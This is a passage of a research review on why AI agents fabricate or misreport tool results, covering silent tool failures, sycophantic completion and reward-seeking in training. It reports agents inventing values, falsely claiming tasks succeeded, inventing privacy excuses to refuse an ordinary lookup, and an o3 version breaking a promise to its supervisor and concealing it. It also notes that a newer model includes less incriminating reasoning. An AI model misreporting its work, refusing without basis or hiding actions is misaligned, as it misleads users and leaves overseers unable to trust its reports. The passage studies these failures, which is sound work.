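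Models favor prior knowledge over a tool result more often when the tool is wrong and they have good reason to be confident. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, about 85% of updates were not harmful even when the model's initial confidence exceeded the support from the tool. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images and found that a wrong tool output overturned a correct answer in only 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Those agents could still see the image, so they had more than memory to rely on.

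Models may also override sources more often on contested topics than on share prices. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to represent source documents faithfully, including ones that opposed their usual position. In 65.1% of its reasoning about opposing documents, a Claude model argued that the source was misinformation and then misrepresented it. On safety and social topics, the figure was 96.7%. GPT-4o more often overrode the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. The study used documents rather than tool results, but an agent that searches the web receives documents through its tools and could misreport them in the same way.

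## When nothing tells the agent that it has no result

In the bank example, unlike Soni's share-price task, the right figure was not in the model's context. The lookup returned `#Zx!!` with the status "ok", so the agent had to work out for itself that it had no balance to report. According to the interface explanation, most fabrication starts this way, when a call fails or never runs and nothing in the context indicates this. The agent then writes what normally follows a tool call, a sentence with a value in it.

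On this account, the invented value may come from the model's expectations, but the agent invents one because the interface doesn't show that the result is missing. This predicts that agents will fabricate results often when tools fail silently and rarely when the failure comes with an error message. Silent failures should lead to fabrication even in short transcripts, and even for values that no model could have memorized.

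### Calls that never ran

In the simplest case, the agent has no result because the harness dropped its call. Gurram's harness did this when a model wrote a call and a final answer in one response. It used ReAct, a text format that predates dedicated tool-calling interfaces. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) describes the ReAct history as a string that starts with the user's question and adds cycles of thought, action and observation until the model gives a final answer.

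A run with a dropped call might go like this (the question and the weather are invented):

1. The prompt lists the weather tools and shows how to lay out a call. The user asks for the temperature in Mumbai.
2. The model writes a line that begins "Action:" and calls the weather tool.
3. Nothing halts the model at the end of that line, so it goes on predicting text. In this format an answer eventually follows a call, and the model writes "Final Answer: It is 31°C in Mumbai."
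4. The harness gives a final answer priority over a call. It finds the answer and ends the run.
5. The weather tool never runs, and the user reads that it is 31°C.

The harness reports no error because nothing violated its rules. Here the model goes straight from the call to the answer, whereas the model in Hugging Face's lesson first wrote a fake observation and then stated the weather in London.

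With native function calling, the model returns its call in a dedicated structure, and an answer that accompanies a call can't end the run. That may help explain why Qwen2.5-14B issued calls so much more often through its native format, although Gurram's comparison counted calls, not fabrications.

Another safeguard is a stop sequence, such as the halting word that fixed the London example, but it can fail too. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose harness used the keyword "Observation" as its stop sequence. Mixtral stopped there, but Llama 3 models kept writing, probably because they tokenize the text differently. The developers had to add a second keyword and switch between the two depending on the model.

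The harness left these agents without a result, but that doesn't explain why they claimed to have one. In 469 runs with commercial models, no tool call was executed. A GPT-4.1-mini judge classed 272 of these runs as fabrication. The other 197 included refusals, placeholders and statements of what the model was about to do. Responses also varied widely between models.

| Model | Runs with no executed call | Of those, judged to be fabrication |
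|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 of 200 | 131 (69%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 120 of 200 | 29 (24%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 of 200 | 46 (57%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30 of 200 | 28 (93%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 of 200 | 24 (86%) |

GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 rarely ended a run without an executed tool call, but when they did, they nearly always reported a result anyway. GPT-4o-mini reported one far less often in such runs. Gurram treats the judge's labels as provisional until people check them, but a second model agreed with nearly all of them.

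A model can also claim a result when there was no tool call for the harness to drop. The forum post *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* describes a test that asked Qwen3 for Apple's share price without giving it any tools. Qwen3 mentioned a tool called "get_stock_price" in its reasoning, concluded that the tool was available, and then gave a price of $193.67. Llama 4 said it had no access to current prices. No harness rule explains Qwen3's answer, but the experiment had only 6 to 14 trials per condition, too few to show how common this is.

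Dropped calls can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Gurram's main experiment changed one argument in the agent's first call, for example from London to Manchester, to see whether the error reached the answer. In an earlier analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of these changes because it had executed hardly any calls, which left almost nothing to corrupt.

### Failures that arrive marked as successes

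When the harness does run the call, the tool can still fail. The failure is *signalled* if the response envelope has an error status, such as "status: error", and *unsignalled* if the envelope marks the call as a success. Sethi and colleagues define V_q(z) as 1 if payload z contains valid data for question q, and 0 otherwise. The agent can read the status directly, but it has to infer V_q(z).

The 1,024 test items cover 16 fictional domains, such as banking, flights and medical results, and eight types of failure. Each item is a question whose answer is an exact value that only one tool can supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call the tool on its first turn and could call it again on the next two, but every call returned the same unusable payload. The prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Gemini 2.5 Pro then classified the answers.

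Sethi and colleagues excluded 336 items from the main analysis because the question asked for something outside the tool's description, so an agent could truthfully say that the tool didn't provide it. On the remaining 688 items, 97 answers (14.10%) were dishonest, meaning that they contained a fabrication or a false excuse. All but one were fabrications. The table shows the rates for each type of failure, with 86 items per type. The neutral prompt omitted the instruction about the tool's value.

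| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers, deployment prompt | Dishonest answers, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Unreadable text, such as `#Zx!!` | ok | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Data without the field that was needed | ok | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% | 5.8% |
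| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Under the deployment prompt, the model never answered dishonestly on any of the 172 items with an error status. This is the best evidence for the interface explanation. The exchanges were short and the values were fictional, yet the model reported the failure correctly whenever the envelope included an error status.

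But these payloads also differed in what appeared in place of the value. An error response has nothing there, whereas a redacted or corrupted response has a string that the model can copy. The fairest comparison is between an error and a successful response with no data, where the gap is only 8 percentage points. Among the responses marked "ok", the rate varies from 3.5% to 45.3%, so what appears in place of the value seems to matter at least as much as the status. Returning an identical payload under both statuses would separate the two effects.

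The 45.3% also includes some fairly harmless answers. If the agent tells a patient that their haemoglobin is "[REDACTED]", the patient can see that something is missing, but the answer still counts as fabrication, just as an invented reading would. An agent that relays a placeholder has copied the tool's output too faithfully, rather than confusing it with its own expectations.

The problem occurs with more than one prompt. Sethi and colleagues found that none of the standard prompts from nine frameworks for building agents included instructions for when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, 24.67% of answers were dishonest, though that test used a simpler procedure and included items outside the tool's scope. Three other models also fabricated more with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one. Adding a declared failure state to the prompt removed most of the dishonesty,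 as the interface explanation predicts.

Models also read explicit fault reports well in a different kind of test. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) gave seven models simulated tools and altered different parts of the exchange. When the tool reported a fault, the models identified its type 91.7% of the time. When the returned data was altered, they gave the right final answer only 45.5% of the time, and only 14.2% when evidence was missing. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been honest admissions of failure, because the scoring required the original answer. In a sample of the missing-evidence cases, a human reviewer could recover at least part of the original answer 68.3% of the time.

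### When "no data" counts as fabrication

Singh (2026) reports a much higher rate in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, classing 56.6% of 396 valid responses as fabrication. The study tested four models with 12 simulated business tools that returned a success code with an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a record containing only an identifier.

Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. Singh counts an answer as fabrication if it presents the absence of data as a finding, so "I was unable to retrieve the profile" is honest but "there is no profile data available" is fabrication. The two answers are close in ordinary use, and an empty list with a success code often does mean that there are no records. An agent that reports no data may be wrong, but it has drawn the usual conclusion from what it received.

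Singh also shows that agents can invent a reason for a missing result instead of inventing the result itself. With a neutral prompt, one of the 396 responses gave a false excuse. When Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, the number rose to 15 of 380. In one of these, the agent refused to give a patient's allergy history "due to privacy and security protocols", although no rule in the prompt or the tool's description prevented the lookup. The tool had returned nothing usable. Nine of the 15 excuses involved the medical-records tool.

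### Silent failures in real services

Simulated tools can show how agents respond to silent failures, but not whether real tools fail silently. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made deliberately imperfect calls to commercial services, including one that searches for people by seniority and company size. All four calls in the table returned HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success.

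| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Not specified | 160,884 |

The service writes "vp" for vice presidents and separates the ends of a range with a comma. When a call used "vice_president", the service returned no people, the same result as a correct search with no matches. When a call used a hyphen in the range, the service ignored the size limit and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search without one. The second error is harder to notice because 160,884 is a plausible answer to the search the agent meant to run.

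Li and colleagues tested altered calls to 27 vendors, excluding calls that a service still interpreted correctly. When a tool's description stated its rules in a form that software could check, all 111 bad calls produced an error. When the rules appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 bad calls failed silently.

They then gave twelve models ordinary tasks involving these services. In 94 runs, the last response had zero rows. The agent tried a different search term in only 11 of these, and never found the right one. In 41% of the 94 runs it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One agent answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, after a search that returned nothing. One model produced eight of the roughly eleven made-up figures. Most answers included some hedging. When the same models received real rows, they didn't claim that there were none.

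The interface also affected how the models worded their calls. When one tool's description gave only one example of a valid department name, the models chose an invalid name in 88 of 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues put the full list of names in the part of the description that software can check, the models chose an invalid name in 0 of 89 attempts.

Sometimes the agent itself changes the request. Another service described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. The service returned 21 plausible cars and no sign that they didn't match what the users had asked for.

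Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform connected them to the vendors, and they tested only services available through it. Still, their finding that rules written in prose go unenforced reflects badly on the vendors and is hard to attribute to the platform, because the silent failures happened after requests had passed the platform's checks.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biology resources and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 were in the services' programming interfaces and 25 were in the code that adapts those interfaces for agents. For instance, one database of antimicrobial peptides shows each peptide's predicted activity on its website but omits it from the data it sends to programs. The agent generally told users about outages and refused logins, but often didn't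 mention that a result might be incomplete. The researchers looked for cases that were likely to fail, so 91 in 198 isn't an estimate of how often such tools fail.

### Silent ingestion

An incomplete result is harder to recognise than an empty one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested this with 30 multi-step tasks, such as reading files, querying a database and adding up figures. The tasks ran on a real file system with nine types of fault, and every task had another route to the right answer. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) produced 2,100 runs with a fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

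Agents gave the correct answer in 45.6% of runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and asserted something wrong or unsupported in 17.3%. The researchers call this last outcome fabrication.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
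| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or record not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data produced more than twice as much fabrication as any other fault. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the correct total was $48,750. The figure for partial data may be too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was applied. For example, it could not shorten a result that had only one row.

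The researchers call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on that data. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

These faults differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a payload-swap test. They kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same, and changed only what the tool returned.

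| Payload | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading part of the data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A statement that the data is unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between fault types. Agents fabricated more than twice as often after receiving misleading data as after a denial. The additional fabrications mostly replaced correct answers, since the rate of honest failure hardly changed. An agent that thinks it already has the data has no reason to look for another source, which it could do if it knew the data was unavailable.

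The effect depended on the model. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. For Llama 3.1 8B the rates were 37% and 33%, so telling this model that it had no data made little difference. Across the main experiment, fault type accounted for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, so most of the variation came from something else.

Retry counts are weaker evidence that agents become more honest when they notice a problem. The researchers report that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs in which they retried a visibly failing call no more than once, and in 7.0% of runs in which they retried it at least three times. But partial data never fails visibly, so those runs all fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. When access was plainly denied, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried. The figures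 do count against the theory that agents invent answers out of something like desperation after repeated failures.

Gurram tested a related problem, in which the tool returns complete and accurate data for the wrong city or patient. He changed the argument in the tool call after the model had written it, so the agent could detect the change only from the result. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents rarely repeated the call with the right argument.

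### Why visible errors still led to wrong answers

The results of the two main fault experiments seem to conflict on visible errors. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after an error under their deployment prompt, but the table above shows fabrication in 6% to 15% of runs with errors such as a timeout or a denied permission.

The tasks explain part of this. In Sethi's test, the agent needed one value from one tool, so after an error it had nothing left to do except report the failure. In the other experiment, the agent could still try to reach an answer another way. An agent that couldn't open a sales file might find an older copy, add up the wrong column and confidently report the total. Its answer would be wrong even though the error message was clear and the agent understood it.

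The scoring also differed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* counts any wrong answer that the agent asserts, including arithmetic slips unrelated to the fault. About half of all retries after a timeout, a network error or a locked database succeeded, and an agent that got the right data this way could still make an ordinary mistake. The 6% to 15% is therefore an upper limit on how much fabrication the errors caused, because it includes wrong answers that would have occurred without any fault.

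The pooled rates also depend on the choice of models. They include Llama 3.1 8B, which fabricated in a third of runs even when the tool returned an explicit message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek never fabricated in the same condition, which matches Sethi's result. Signalling a failure seems to prevent most fabrication in capable models, provided the agent has no other way to arrive at a wrong answer.

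### Is accepting incomplete data a mistake?

The agent that reported $32,000 added up the rows it received. It expected the tool to have returned every row, as tools usually do, but it did not confuse the tool's output with a figure it had expected. As with the formatter that dropped the word "estimated", the original error was in the data that reached the agent.

A calculation shows when this trust is reasonable. Suppose that 1% of reads lose some rows without notice and that 90% of the shortened results look complete. If every full result also looks complete, the chance that a complete-looking result is missing rows is

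0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%.

An agent that checked every such result would waste nearly all of its checks. Now suppose the agent has also seen a row count that doesn't match, and that such a mismatch appears for 95% of shortened results and 1% of full ones. The chance of missing rows becomes

0.009 × 0.95 / (0.009 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 46%,

and reporting the total without checking is careless. The numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends on what else the agent had seen. `#Zx!!` needs no such calculation, because it can't be a balance.

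*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on simulated airline and shop requests. In one test, the agent tried to change a reservation and the tool reported success, but the reservation stayed the same. The agent could have found this out by looking up the reservation again. In 101 of 141 runs, it relied on the false report, usually by telling the user that the change had gone through.

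| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|
| Before relying on the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

In 84 of the 101 runs, the agent had seen nothing that contradicted the tool when it first passed on the false claim, so it's hard to call this confusion. Of the 27 agents that saw contradicting evidence afterwards, 26 no longer stood by the claim at the end.

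The agents could have checked the reservation, though, and some did. One version of GPT-5.6 reread it before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and was misled in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread it and was misled in all 30 of its runs. Whether agents checked also depended on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue that led agents to reread the reservation, agents were misled in all 115 runs, up from 76.

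In another of their tests, the tool returned a round trip with the return flight moved to a date before the outbound flight. Agents treated the false date as correct in 149 of 149 runs. This was not a reasonable inference, because both dates were in the same result and the agent had all it needed to see that one was wrong. The agents followed the tool's text and ignored what they knew about travel. They weren't confusing the result with an expectation, since anyone who expects a return flight to come after the outbound one should have noticed the problem.

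Silent failures therefore lead to at least two kinds of error. In the first, the agent has no value and writes one that looks typical, such as the temperature in Mumbai or the number of engineers in the United States. Here the model's expectations do replace a tool result. In the second, the agent accepts a faulty value, as with the half-read sales table and the impossible return date. Studies that count both as fabrication can make agents seem to invent values more often than they do.

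Reasoning helps with the second kind. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that fabrication with partial data rose from 38% to 52% when agents acted without first writing out their reasoning, while the overall share of correct answers stayed the same. Some of these results must have contained signs that they were incomplete, and agents that reasoned were more likely to notice them. By contrast, an instruction never to invent values left fabrication with partial data at 40%, presumably because an agent adding up half a table has no indication that it is inventing anything.

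## Training that rewards a finished and welcome answer

An agent that receives `#Zx!!` could tell the customer that it has no balance to report. According to the training explanation, it gives a figure instead because training rewarded complete-looking or pleasing answers more than admissions of failure. The result is *sycophantic completion*, in which the agent reports the finished or welcome outcome that the user or grader seems to want, whatever the tool returned.

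On this account, an agent can misreport a result even when the transcript is short, the record of the call is clear and the agent isn't confused about who wrote what. Its errors should tend to make results look better than they were, and they may change if the model expects a different reward.

### When guessing earns more than admitting ignorance

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model whose guess has a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this kind of scoring abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

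A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the guess is right with probability p, the average score for guessing is

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c).

For the 20% guess, the break-even penalty is 0.25 points. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing loses 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence level t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. Substituting this penalty for c gives p > t, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the stated level.

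Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. Developers want their models to do well on such tests, so the models may learn to guess. A search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing useful. But Kalai and colleagues' proof shows only which answer scores best, not how much any real model has learned from this incentive.

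Training can reward an invented bank balance when the grader doesn't know the right figure and can only judge whether the answer looks right. A grader who knew the figure would almost never reward an invented one, because the chance of guessing $1,950.75 to the cent is practically zero. Without that knowledge, the reward depends on how likely the grader is to accept the answer, and penalties only help if the grader can find the errors. If an invented balance passes 60% of the time, inventing one earns 0.6 points on average without a penalty. If the grader deducts a point for each invention it catches, the average is still 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4).

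Singh cites a 2023 study of chatbots, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, as evidence that models give socially agreeable answers rather than truthful ones. Companies often train models on people's ratings, and someone who can't check the answers may give a higher rating to the more welcome one, which for an agent is usually a report that the job is done.

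### Agents that report success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false claims of success in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, shop and telecom customers. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. After each run, the benchmark checks whether the agent left the simulated system in the right state. Agents failed this check in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, treating "successfully" as a sign of a false success, for example, and "unable" as a sign of an honest failure.

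| Customers | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes made up 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

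The sorting relied on wording, so an agent that truthfully reported a refund but forgot to cancel the order might count as a false success. This probably didn't happen often, since a manual check of 100 runs with this label confirmed it for about 92% of them.

The low telecom rate fits the training explanation, because a customer who can check the phone would catch a false claim. It also fits honest error, because the same customer can give the agent better information by telling it that the phone still has no signal. Telecom tasks may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to checking.

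In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so no one has to interpret their wording. Advani found "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry. The models were older, and the figure excludes two agent designs that write "success" regardless of the outcome. False successes typically came from agents that had read data without changing anything. No tool had reported a change in those runs, so a misleading success message can't explain the claim.

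Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review, which its context contradicted, or didn't mention the unread files.

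Some models claim to have taken actions that they have no tool to perform. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open models without tools. In 8.7% of responses, the model claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as "Done! I've set a reminder", and in another 37.2% it promised something it couldn't do. When the models had a memory tool, 10.4% of responses included a claim that the model had saved a preference when it had not called the tool. These models can decline, and did so openly in 41.2% of the responses without tools.

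These figures don't show why the agents made false claims, but Advani also found a way training could encourage such claims. Developers often use language models as judges, so Advani asked five models, with five different prompts, whether agents had completed their tasks. One comparison paired agents that had falsely claimed success with agents that had admitted failure. Both had failed, so an accurate judge would have rated them about the same, but the judges rated the honest agent as less successful in 70% to 82% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt.

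If a company trained an agent with rewards from judges like these, the agent would lose points for admitting failure. Advani didn't train any agents, so this is only a plausible cause of sycophantic completion.

### Excuses that suit the operator

An agent might also try to please the operator who wrote its instructions. This could explain the invented safety excuses in Singh's experiment. These excuses became more common in all four models when the system prompt included privacy language, reaching 5.0% of responses for GPT-4o.

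The safety excuses in these averages came mostly from runs with one tool. When the medical-records tool returned nothing usable, the two GPT models gave a safety excuse in 9 of 16 runs. No model gave one when a financial or stock-checking tool failed.

Singh calls this a form of "institutional sycophancy", because the answer appears to comply with safety rules but doesn't describe what happened. A simpler explanation is that the model made an honest mistake. Its new instructions prohibited sharing restricted or confidential information, and it might have thought this covered a patient's allergies. The empty tool result gave no other reason for the missing record.

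Almost any outcome can also be explained as pleasing someone. Inventing a balance might please the user, and refusing to give one might please the operator. The training explanation therefore predicts an agent's behavior only if it specifies in advance whom the agent will try to please.

### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Since almost every task has a grader, a model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

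One study examined unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

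| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after, so it already behaved as if the grader rewarded completion. In one run, it reasoned that the grader would run tests and that admitting failure wouldn't pass them. It then made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

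A second test was closer to misreporting, because the model had to falsify figures in regulatory reports to avoid negative consequences. Again, beliefs about the grader had a large effect on the late version and a small one on the early version. In separate tests of coding style, reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to the grader's preferences, but had much less effect on how it chose between users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law. This is evidence against the idea that later versions simply absorbed all the documents better.

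This is the strongest evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. But Højmark and colleagues studied models that hadn't yet had safety training, and companies don't release models at that stage. They also didn't test how the models reported unusable tool results.

### Reasoning training and missing tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied another possible side effect of reinforcement learning. They chose 296 tools and wrote questions that each required one of them. They then tested models with either no tools or only an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged whether each response contained a *tool hallucination*, meaning that the tested model made up a tool or used the unsuitable one.

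Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tool-use tasks with the same data and rewards. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, while the other called tools directly.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool hallucination with no tools | Tool hallucination with an unsuitable tool | Average reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
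| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning. However, the version that reasoned also learned the tasks much better, as its reward shows. It may have made up more tools because training affected it more, rather than because it reasoned.

Training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also increased tool hallucination. This fits the scoring argument, since every such problem has an answer and declining to give one never earns a point. But in models that let users switch reasoning on and off, switching it on often had a small effect. When no tools were available, it raised Qwen3-32B's hallucination rate from 5.1% to 8.8%. Reasoning can also help, as it did when agents received partial data.

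The October 2025 version of the paper described the link between reasoning and tool hallucination as causal. The final version calls it an association, which is what these experiments support.

Yin and colleagues also examined how training on mathematics had changed the model internally. They compared each layer's activity before and after training, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some early and middle layers for questions about missing tools, so training had changed how the model processed questions it wasn't trained on.

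They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish correct responses from hallucinated ones using the activity in each layer. The classifiers worked best from layer 20 onwards in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Even there, they scored about 0.14 above chance, which is only about 64% accuracy. The results show where the two kinds of response differ most, but not what causes the hallucination.

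This evidence bears only indirectly on misreported tool results, because neither setting gives the model a correct result to misreport. Using an unsuitable tool is a different failure from misreporting its output. The setting with no tools is closer, because a model can make up both a tool and its result, as Qwen3 did with Apple's share price.

### What companies report about newer models

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model, released in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks. It is also "less honest under pressure", meaning that it more often agrees to state falsehoods it considers fairly harmless when the system prompt asks for them.

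The trade-off in the scoring argument also appears in the card's results on factual questions without tools. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same. A test that counted only right answers would have favored Mythos 5.1, which guessed more.

*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026) cites Anthropic's own testing, in which 4.6% of the earlier Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement on a problem close to misreporting tool results, although a summary can be dishonest without involving one.

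OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags can cover much besides false reports, so the figure doesn't measure how often either model fabricates a tool result.

If these improvements came from changes in training, they fit the idea that training affects honesty. They don't show that rewards for finished answers caused the earlier problem, because more capable models may also make fewer honest mistakes.

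### Why don't declared errors have the same effect?

In Sethi and colleagues' main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash never answered dishonestly after a declared error. If training had given models a general tendency to please, a declared error should lead to fabrication as readily as a corrupted payload. The result is strong evidence against a tendency to give a welcome answer whatever the circumstances, at least in that model and in short exchanges. Some of its other answers, such as telling a customer that their balance is "[REDACTED]", are also hard to explain as attempts to please.

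One reply is that models learned to invent welcome answers only when graders were unlikely to notice. A grader who sees an error in the log is less likely to accept an invented balance, so inventing one would earn less reward. This would explain the result, but the training and interface explanations would then both predict more fabrication when the failure is hard to see, so the result couldn't favor either.

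Agents do sometimes make false claims after a visible failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for instance because a web page timed out or a program for running tests crashed. In some of the 3,600 responses, the model still claimed success. The results may differ from those of Sethi's test because of what the agent has to make up. "The tests pass" is a short claim that sounds the same whether or not it is true, whereas a bank balance requires a specific number. If so, sycophantic completion would explain false claims about finished work more often than it explains invented values.

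### Telling a motivated misreport from an honest error

Here, a misreport counts as *motivated* if it depends on what the model expects someone to reward or welcome, whether or not the model has feelings about the outcome. An honest error depends only on the evidence and how the model processes it. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to keep the tool result the same and change the incentive.

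| What the experiment changes | If misreports are motivated | If misreports are honest errors |
|---|---|---|
| What the model believes the grader rewards | The rate of misreports changes | The rate stays about the same |
| Which outcome the user hopes for | Errors tend to match the user's hopes | Errors are unrelated to the user's hopes |
| Whether the user can check the claim, without giving the agent more information | False claims become rarer | The rate stays about the same |

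Højmark's method could provide the first test, with `#Zx!!` in place of the promise. For the second, suppose customers ask whether a payment has gone through, and the lookup returns an unreadable payload. Half of them are waiting for their rent to arrive, and half hope to stop a transfer they made by mistake. If the agent reports that the payment went through in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, it is favoring good news. If the rate is 20% in both groups, it may simply expect most payments to succeed. (These rates are invented.)

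Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by looking only at failed tasks, because a false report about a failed task is nearly always more favorable than the truth. They would also need to count how often agents report failure after succeeding, since an agent that confuses two test logs should sometimes make that mistake.

A model's written reasoning can reveal a motive, as it did when o3 considered what the grader would accept. But if the reasoning states no motive, that is only weak evidence that the error was honest, particularly in newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

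Training could also lead a model to make false reports even when it doesn't expect a reward for them. A model that was rewarded for finished answers might write them out of habit, much as it learned to follow role markers. Changing its beliefs about the grader would then make no difference, even though training had caused the problem. To detect such a habit, researchers could give the same unusable tool results to versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, and check whether the later versions invent more values.

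## What the model still represents when it gives the wrong value

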